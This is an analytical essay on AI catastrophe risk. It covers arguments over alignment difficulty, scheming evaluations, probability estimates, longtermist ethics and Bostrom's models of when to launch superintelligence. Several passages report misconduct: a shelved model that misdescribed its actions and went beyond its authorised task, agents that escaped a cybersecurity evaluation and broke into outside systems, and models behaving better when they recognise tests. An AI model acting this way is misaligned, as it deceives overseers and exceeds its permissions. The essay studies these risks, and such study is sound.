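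Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values. People do business every day with strangers whose values they would dislike. Chalmers answers that a system much more powerful than us would have little reason to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Chalmers seems right if one machine dominates. But many machines that needed courts and contracts to deal with one another might maintain a legal system, and people could benefit from it as long as the machines had a reason to include them.

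### Alignment by default

The most serious opponents of the case for danger accept that a hostile or indifferent superintelligence is possible but deny the third premise. For instance, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control.

Optimists about alignment start from how models learn. A model that predicts human writing has to learn what people mean by cruelty, or by keeping a promise. If you ask one today whether sterilising everybody would be a good way to end disease, it will explain why not. Models have learned this before becoming capable of anything like taking over the world, so optimists argue that training only has to strengthen ideas that are already there.

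Engineers also have far more control over a model than parents have over a child. They can adjust every number inside it, run it through millions of situations and go back to an earlier version if they don't like the result. Most children grow up reasonably decent even though their parents can do none of this. Faults should also appear first in weak systems, where they do little damage, and companies have a commercial reason to fix them because customers don't want an assistant that lies.

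This is a strong case, and the older arguments about machines that misunderstand their instructions do little to weaken it. The better reply is that a system can understand a value without holding it, just as a con artist has to understand trust very well without being trustworthy. A model that has learned what honesty is has also learned what a rater will accept, and in the example above, giving raters what they will accept earns higher ratings than being honest.

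Engineers also can't safely create a situation in which a model could really take over, so they can't train it in one. A machine with other aims might cooperate only until it expected to gain more by stopping. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that unsafe systems might imitate benevolence until they became powerful.

That warning is hard to test, because good behaviour would look the same either way. It also assumes a lot about the model, which would need a lasting aim of its own, enough understanding of its situation to know when to hide that aim, and the consistency to hide it through millions of trials. Optimists can fairly ask where the aim would come from if nothing in training rewarded it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research among the grounds for its expectations about its models. If researchers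 struggle to make such a model on purpose, making one by accident may be harder than the warning suggests, at least with present methods.

### What current models do

Researchers call it scheming when a model pursues an aim of its own and hides this from the people overseeing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of deception, reported that a new form of training had made covert rule-breaking much rarer in OpenAI's models. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which made them behave better, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

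Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of its tests, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. All of its violations then come from the remaining tests, where it breaks the rules 10% of the time. If it treats real work like those unrecognised tests, it will misbehave at ten times the rate measured in testing.

Anthropic's assessments of its own models are mostly reassuring. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 for sabotage and awareness of evaluation, among other things, and described the model as broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. In its February 2026 risk report, the company claimed to find no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment that depended on context.

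Later ratings of alignment risk have gradually risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, calls the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* says the company again rated the risk as very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. The rating for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is "low". More capable models can do more harm if something goes wrong, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that the models behave worse.

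Critics doubt that the tests can support such confident ratings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's honesty about its limits, but argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that its own findings put in doubt. The critique doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with the decision to release that model, but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it is rating a product it wants to sell.

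A less reassuring case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

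It had also become better at finishing tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is roughly what we would expect from Omohundro's argument. A system that training has made very good at getting past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle, even if it has no wish to survive or to harm anyone.

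The same pattern has appeared outside internal tests. Digital Trends reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into outside systems while trying to complete their assignment.

OpenAI caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, as optimists predicted companies would. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. That may work, but if testers reward reports that look honest to them, and are sometimes wrong, the model will partly learn to look honest. In an earlier report on misalignment, OpenAI wrote that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

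So far, companies have had to work to get the conduct they wanted from their models, and they have sometimes failed. These results support a mild form of the third premise, since models often end up with other aims besides the intended ones. The results don't show that any current model has a stable secret aim, and they can't show how a much more capable system would behave.

### Estimates of catastrophe

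People who have studied this evidence and these arguments disagree widely about the chance of disaster. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will almost certainly die if people rush to build superintelligence.

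Much of this disagreement is about how difficult alignment is. Haggstrom (2024) compares levels of difficulty to building a steam engine, flying to the Moon in the Apollo project, and settling P vs NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He places the common view around the first two and Yudkowsky's at P vs NP or beyond. Haggstrom used to doubt whether Yudkowsky should express so much pessimism in public. He now thinks that if alignment is that hard, staying quiet would add to a false consensus, and a developer who believed that consensus might release a system that had only looked safe in the laboratory.

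Small differences at each step of the argument also compound. Someone who gives each of the three premises a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, will put the chance that all three are true at 73%. At 50% each, the chance is 12.5%, and at 20% it is less than 1%. The premises aren't independent, because a discovery about how training works could change the odds of more than one, but the calculation still shows how reasonable people could reach such different overall estimates.

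Two people can also give the same probability of catastrophe for opposite reasons. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, arrives at 5%. So does someone who thinks it has only a 5% chance of arriving but would certainly kill everyone. The first might want better safety research, while the second would want nobody to build it.

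We have no record of past cases to check these figures against. The survey also suggests that many respondents don't have a settled number in mind. The median rose to 10% when AI Impacts asked specifically about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe.

The estimates support the claim that the outcome could be very bad, but they are far too rough to show how much a particular safety measure would reduce the risk. They also depend on what people expect others to do about the danger. A researcher who says 5% because she expects thousands of people to work hard on alignment would give a higher figure if she expected them to stop.

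## How much is at stake for the living and for future generations

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Two people who both give superintelligence a 5% chance of causing one can still disagree widely about how much would be lost. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people. In this case they are the people alive now, so the stake is about eight billion lives, plus any extra years a good outcome would give them. On an impersonal view, the good of people who may or may not come to exist also counts, so the stake includes everyone who could ever live.

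In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. At today's population, the first war would kill nearly eight billion people and the second about 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would end human history. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years.

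### What the living could lose

The stake for people alive today is large even without counting future generations. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million people who now die each year.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He considered this roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so a person-affecting utilitarian would see extinction risk as very important but not as overriding all other concerns. At 40 years each, eight billion people would lose 320 billion years of life.

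The stake grows if some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. If everyone could otherwise live the 1,400 years he later calculated, the living would lose more than 11 trillion years of life to extinction, 35 times what they would lose without such technology. It is unclear whether a person's thousandth year would be worth as much to them as their fortieth. Extra money adds little to people's well-being once their basic needs are met, but Bostrom suggests that longer lives and greater mental powers might not lose their value in the same way.

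This possibility also gives people alive today a reason to want AI developed quickly. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh deaths from ageing against deaths in a catastrophe, as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper on timing.

### A billionth of the future each year

Bostrom's impersonal argument starts from the energy that stars are now giving off unused. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, and estimates how many minds its stars could support if people ran them on computers:

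10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star ÷ 10^17 operations per second per mind = 10^38 minds

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that computers can have minds, he also gives an estimate that counts only biological people, with ten billion around each star. On that estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

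Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, and each year is worth about the same, a one-year delay loses a billionth of its value and a ten-million-year delay loses 1%. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point also gains 1%. Anyone who cares about the total value of the future should therefore accept a delay of ten million years in exchange for one percentage point less risk.

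The number of lives does not affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides equally, so only the length of the future matters. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a hundred million. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four".

The number of lives matters when people compare reducing the risk with other ways of doing good. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses a much smaller future, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. He proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Avoiding extinction isn't enough, because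 a rich civilisation of machines that felt nothing would also count as a catastrophe, since nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, meaning everything after, say, the next hundred years. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

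Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, some last because the world can settle into a state that is hard to leave. Extinction is the clearest example. A superintelligence that took power could create another such state, since it could copy itself indefinitely and watch for any threat to its rule. So could a dictator who gave a superintelligence his own goals and handed over power to it before he died. If people can change the chance of ending up in such a state, the effect could last as long as civilisation does.

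In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that the future holds at least 10^24 lives in expectation, and they also consider more cautious estimates of 10^18 and 10^14. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. That would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so each $100 would save the equivalent of a trillion lives on the main estimate and 100 on the lowest. They compare this with malaria bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100.

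On the lowest estimate, AI safety work is the only one of Greaves and MacAskill's examples that clearly beats bednets. Strengthening health systems against pandemics falls slightly short, and searching for the remaining large asteroids does far worse. But the AI example has the weakest evidence, because they have no hard data on how much safety work lowers the risk. They aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best ways of helping the far future.

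### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad, who also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that if existential risk is as high as many longtermists believe, humanity probably won't last long enough for reducing it to have astronomical value.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century, a 64% chance of getting through two and a 51% chance of getting through three. Adding up these chances for all future centuries gives four full centuries, or five if we include the one in which the catastrophe happens. If *r* is the risk per century:

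expected number of full centuries = (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If people halve this century's risk from 20% to 10% but the risk in each later century stays at 20%, the expected number of centuries humanity survives rises from 4 to 4.5. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to 5, a gain of only one century, however many stars humanity could one day reach.

Later centuries might be more valuable than this one because more people will live in them or because people will live better. Thorstad considers a case in which the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as ours, and the hundredth is worth 10,000 times as much. If the risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's to 18% is worth only 4.5 times the present century. If the risk is 0.2% in every century, cutting this century's by the same proportion is worth nearly 50,000 times as much as the present century. Someone who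 thinks the danger is high and permanent therefore has less reason to expect astronomical benefits from reducing it.

These benefits can still be large. If ten billion people live in each century, 50 billion will live over five centuries, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 500 million lives in expectation. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion can achieve, that would still make AI safety competitive with bednets. Thorstad makes a good argument against strong longtermism, but the case for making the risk a priority remains strong.

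Defenders of astronomical value usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon become very low. Thorstad uses an example to show why the length of this period matters. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but would probably live a long life afterwards, you should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, you would almost certainly die even if you survived the weekend, so you might do better to enjoy the time you had. Similarly, if the risk to humanity is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the high risk lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

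Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass: people may become wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, or humanity may settle other planets. He finds all of them too weak. A colony on Mars might survive an asteroid hitting Earth, for instance, but it would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence. He leaves aside whether AI itself could end the danger, because that raises too many questions for one paper.

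Bostrom argues that a civilisation with mature technology would have few dangerous inventions left to discover, and would have superintelligent advice on avoiding disasters. If he is right, a successful transition to superintelligence could itself end the time of perils, which is the most important possibility here. But superintelligence might instead give rival states better weapons without making them more willing to cooperate, and the danger could then last for centuries.

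Getting through this century could be very valuable even if the risk will probably stay high afterward. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1% per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Getting through this century is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5, or about 105 centuries, compared with five if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

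### The moral mathematics

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists often get these calculations wrong. The first mistake is to treat the risk over all of history as if people today could control it. Bostrom's 10^16 lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. For even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, existential risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. A seemingly tiny reduction in total risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk in each century.

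The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. In one of their models, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe would cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that this rises to between $12,500 and $625,000 if the total risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, because people saved from a plague may soon die in some other catastrophe. With a total risk of 1%, the original figures hardly change.

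The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay large, when standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion. Digital minds that can be copied could completely change this outlook.

Thorstad is right that anyone doing these calculations should include all three factors. The first two reduce the stake much less if the risk falls sharply after the transition, so their effect depends mainly on the probability of a time of perils.

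### Small chances of vast value

Strong longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. If some outcomes are large enough, very small probabilities can then decide everything. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom also considers a future of 10^52 lives, most of them on computers. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^30 lives. (He gives a figure ten billion times smaller, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

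Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh everything else. Suppose you could either save a million people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10^24 future lives. The gamble has an expected value of a trillion lives, so maximizing expected value means taking it, even though you would almost certainly let a million people die without securing any future lives. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may depend on how people should treat very small probabilities.

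One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But if a million donors could each lower the risk by one in ten million, none of them would give under this rule, even though together they could lower the risk by ten percentage points.

It helps to separate the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe from the chance that the future is enormous. AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, and the world's combined efforts could plausibly change that noticeably, so this part of the case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A future of 10^52 lives is much more speculative, but people who refuse to count it can still count people alive now and those born in the next few centuries.

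Tiny effects are also very hard to estimate. Nobody can tell whether a $100 donation to safety research lowers the risk by one part in a trillion or raises it by the same amount, since the research might help companies build more capable systems sooner. Multiplying such an estimate by 10^24 doesn't make it more reliable.

### People who may never exist

Some philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, think that making people happy is good but that creating more happy people is neutral. A couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they might have had. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations wouldn't add to the loss. Thorstad notes that a position like this might hold even if the number of possible future lives is astronomical, because it assigns no value to creating any of them.

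The view also has difficulties. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer. If a child's future misery is a reason not to create it, defenders of neutrality have to explain why a child's future happiness isn't a reason to create it. Our choices also affect who is born. A decision about where to store nuclear waste would change people's jobs and homes, and therefore which couples met and when they conceived. If the waste leaked 300 years later, the people it poisoned would never have existed without that decision. If they had lives worth living, the decision wouldn't have made any of them worse off, yet it seems wrong to have left the waste there.

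People can also care about humanity's survival without believing that possible people have claims on us. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that people owe some loyalty to. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what we inherited from our ancestors. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they don't obviously grow with the number of people who could live. Someone could feel a strong duty to keep humanity going and still see no reason to wait ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

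### Surviving and flourishing

The impersonal argument so far has mostly been about whether humanity survives, but MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that improving the futures in which it does could be equally important. He treats the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how good a surviving world would be, compared with the best that people could feasibly achieve. As an illustration close to his own views, he puts the chance of survival at 80% and the value of a surviving world at 10% of its potential.

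| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Surviving worlds flourish fully | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving world would achieve 10% of its potential value, then achieving full flourishing would add 36 times as much expected value as making survival certain. Raising the value of a surviving world from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

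The figure of 10% seems low, but MacAskill thinks a future could be wonderful by our standards and still fall far short of what is possible. Many people asked to imagine a utopia would describe a society like ours without its worst problems. That society might still treat digital minds badly or waste most of the resources in space.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also be the ones that would flourish least if they survived. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would reach 19% of its potential if it survived, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and would reach 1%. Someone who prevents a catastrophe then has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world. On average, the future they save would reach only 1.9% of its potential, about a fifth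 of the 10% average for the two worlds.

The factor of 36 depends heavily on the starting figures, and in Forethought's examples it ranges from 1.9 to 9,801. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous society on Earth would achieve 80% of what matters would find certain survival and full flourishing equally valuable, since each would add 0.16. It is also much easier to tell whether humanity has survived than whether it has reached a tenth of its potential.

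MacAskill thinks the weakest part of his case is the claim that people can do much to improve the long-run future. A foundation can fund alignment research on its own, but rules on digital minds or the ownership of space probably require international agreement. Many of these questions will also arise later, when AI systems can help answer them and work done now may have become irrelevant. But few people work on them now, so there may still be easy progress to make. MacAskill claims only that flourishing and survival have roughly similar priority, not that flourishing deserves more effort.

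Even if aligning superintelligence keeps people alive, most of the future's potential value could still be lost. A corrigible machine, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, would be much safer than one that resists, but it could also serve a dictator. MacAskill therefore wants advanced AI to be corrigible and also to have good values that it can reflect on.

These aims can conflict. Suppose developers could give a machine better values only by making it harder to correct. Doing so might raise the value of a surviving world from 10% to 20% but cut the chance of survival from 80% to 50%. Expected value would rise from 0.08 to 0.10, so someone who cared only about expected value would choose the riskier machine. That choice would also add 2.4 billion expected deaths among people alive today, which would be appalling on a person-affecting view. MacAskill doesn't say people should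 always maximise expected value, and he notes that special obligations to the living generally favour survival.

He also suggests aiming for what he calls "viatopia" rather than choosing an ideal future now. In this state, the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, and people can still decide carefully where to go next. Bostrom similarly warns that if a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity one wish for its future, people might agree on a wish that seemed ideal and turned out to be a terrible mistake. A machine that people could still correct would give them a chance to change their minds, provided enough of them had a say.

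Some futures could be worse than extinction, such as those with vast numbers of digital minds in constant pain. MacAskill counts these as failures of flourishing, because humanity might survive in them, and says preventing them could be the top priority for people with certain values. Forethought's calculations assume that the future would be good on average if humanity survives. If it would be bad on average, raising the chance of survival would do harm.

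## Whether to hurry or to wait

Each year's delay in building a helpful superintelligence could mean tens of millions of deaths among people alive today. If all future generations count too, that loss is tiny compared with a catastrophe, which would destroy nearly everything at stake. Bostrom argued for patience on this basis in "Astronomical Waste". In his 2026 paper on timing, he works out what follows if only people alive today count, and mostly reaches the opposite conclusion.

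He objects to critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays safe. He compares it to heart surgery instead. An untreated patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. Surgery could kill him at once or give him many healthy years. Whether he should have it now depends on how bad the disease is and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. The comparison works for each person separately, but it leaves out that a failed superintelligence might also kill the person's family, who would survive a failed operation.

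### The highest risk worth taking

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If the risk of failure is *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

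The general rule uses the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁:

launch now if risk < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

With a constant annual death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so 40 years means a rate of 2.5% and 1,400 years means 0.07%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those longer lives were also twice as good.

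The figure of 97% depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future, valuing a year of life less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years and one of 40 years counts for about 18. If life gets longer but no better, the highest acceptable risk by his formula falls from 97% to 44%.

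Few people would flip a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Bostrom allows for this by assuming that each extra year adds slightly less value than the one before. In his middle case, based on studies in health economics, a life twice as long is only 67% better, so people would want at least a 60% chance of success before taking the gamble. The assumption makes little difference when the possible gain is enormous. Without discounting, it lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

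The rule also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome, but a tyrant who controlled a superintelligence could keep people alive in misery. If the harm of a failed launch equalled the benefit of 1,400 good years of life, the highest acceptable risk of failure would be 49%.

### How long to wait

People can also launch later, once safety research has lowered the risk. Suppose a launch today would carry a risk *P*, and research lowers this risk at a rate *g*. Waiting another year gives everyone an extra *g* × *P* chance of reaching the 1,400 years. But a fraction *m*₀ of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 1 − *P* chance of reaching it. People also get to live through the year itself, which adds one year to set against the hundreds at stake. The gain and the loss are equal when:

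(*g* × *P*) ÷ *m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) ÷ *m*₁

Solving for *P* gives the risk at which it is best to launch:

launch when *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *g*)

Bostrom's Appendix A gives a formula for the launch date, which leads to the same risk. He converts yearly progress into a continuous rate, *g*, which is 0.105 when risk falls by 10% each year.

The following figures are calculated from that formula, do not appear in his paper, and assume a 50% risk today. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 18.6%, which gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If the risk falls by half each year, the best wait is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is 3.4%. (Using 0.10 and 0.50 as continuous rates instead gives waits of 9.5 and 4.8 years, with launch risks of 19% and 4.6%.) If the risk falls by only 1% a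 year, it is best to launch at once, because 50% is already below the 69% threshold for launching.

People gain most from a long wait when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, there is soon nothing left to wait for, and if it is very slow, people die while waiting. The exact length of people's lives after a successful launch hardly matters. If they lived for a million years instead of 1,400, the level of risk at which it is best to launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

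The death rate before launch matters much more, and the model sets it too high, which makes waiting look worse than it is. At a constant 2.5% a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die next year, over three times the real number. An average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies each year, because most deaths come late in life. At the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the best plan in the 10% example would be to wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 6%. The best wait is somewhere between 9 and 20 years, because the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age. So even on Bostrom's own moral assumptions, the case for hurrying is weaker than it is in his basic model.

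His other adjustments can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the same example, discounting at 3% a year lengthens it from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, people lose more by waiting, and the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even an infinitely good life would leave a wait of about three and a half years, since people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Adding the middle level of risk aversion raises the wait back to 8.4 years. The table shows some of Bostrom's results with all three adjustments.

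| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 46.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |

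Estimates of the risk of catastrophe span the table's full range, from about 1% to near certainty, and nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers that risk. The table therefore shows which beliefs would justify a long wait, but not when to launch. Someone who thinks the risk is 95% and falls by 1% a year should want to wait nearly half a century, even if she cares only about people alive today.

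### Riches and longer lives

Risk aversion matters much more if superintelligence mainly makes people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. At 1% a year, 40 years of use would carry a 33% chance of extinction. Jones finds that the best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer, and that people should accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

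A simple example (not one of Jones's) shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 points, and a tenfold rise in income adds 2.3. People who want to maximize their average points would accept up to a 28% risk of death for the higher income. Now suppose extra income loses value so quickly that a tenfold rise adds only 0.9 points and no fortune could add more than 1. They would then accept up to a 13% risk for the tenfold rise and at most 14% for unlimited wealth. But doubling everyone's lifespan would double their points, so it would justify up to a 50% risk in both cases.

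The promise of abundance therefore gives people who are already comfortable little reason to risk their lives, and the case for accepting a high risk depends mainly on the medical benefits. If superintelligence were much better at making people rich than at keeping them alive, people in rich countries should be far more cautious than Bostrom's main tables suggest.

### If future generations count

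On an impersonal view, the deaths of individuals during the wait matter much less, and the main cost of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose this background hazard is *h* a year. If the only aim is for humanity to get through safely, and the value of the years spent waiting doesn't count, the rule becomes:

launch when *P* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *g*)

On the impersonal view, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a starting launch risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people should wait about 38 years and launch at a risk of just under 1% (39 years if the 10% is a continuous rate). This calculation isn't in Bostrom's paper, which leaves the impersonal view for later work, though he cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that balances the same two risks. The person-affecting version of the example gave a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 18.6%, so the choice between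 the two moral views matters more than any of his adjustments.

A government using this rule could still reach a different answer from humanity's. If it feared a 1% chance each year that its enemies would destroy it, it would launch once the risk fell to about 9%, nine times the level that would be best for everyone. Research that lowered the risk from 15% to 8% could then make things worse, because the government would launch instead of waiting.

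Many people care about those who come later as well as themselves, and even a fairly small concern for the future removes most of the case for hurrying. One LessWrong reader of the paper suggested testing a compromise in which someone would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. This would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

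### Swift to harbour

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a sufficiently advanced AI exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Afterward, they can examine the advanced AI directly under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown as the easier problems run out.

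Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and that it falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, to 11%, and then at 50% a year for a year, to under 6%. If progress then slowed to 10% a year, waiting any longer would do people now alive more harm than good. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his own scenarios, it is better to have the system ready sooner, because the period of rapid safety progress can then start earlier. Once the system is ready, the best pause is often a few months to a few years.

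The two halves of this advice may conflict. A company that wants to pause safely at the end needs a lead over its rivals, and Bostrom says any lead is now only a few months. If every company speeds up, the first to finish may have no time to pause. His advice also assumes that researchers can safely contain the finished system while they study it. If it could escape or deceive them, the pause, when they expect to learn the most, might also be the most dangerous time.

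Events outside the laboratory could also change how long a pause should last. Rising death rates caused by systems just short of superintelligence would be a reason to shorten it, while progress against ageing would be a reason to lengthen it. Bostrom gives the example of people learning that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with less risk of dying than ten years of waiting carries now.

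### Learning from tests

In Bostrom's most complicated model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk, for example, has a 20% chance of failing the test.

If the system passed even one such test before researchers had made it any safer, the average risk would fall from 50% to about 20%, and if it failed, the average would rise to about 80%. But the test is poor at telling moderate risks apart, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%. People who use these tests should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

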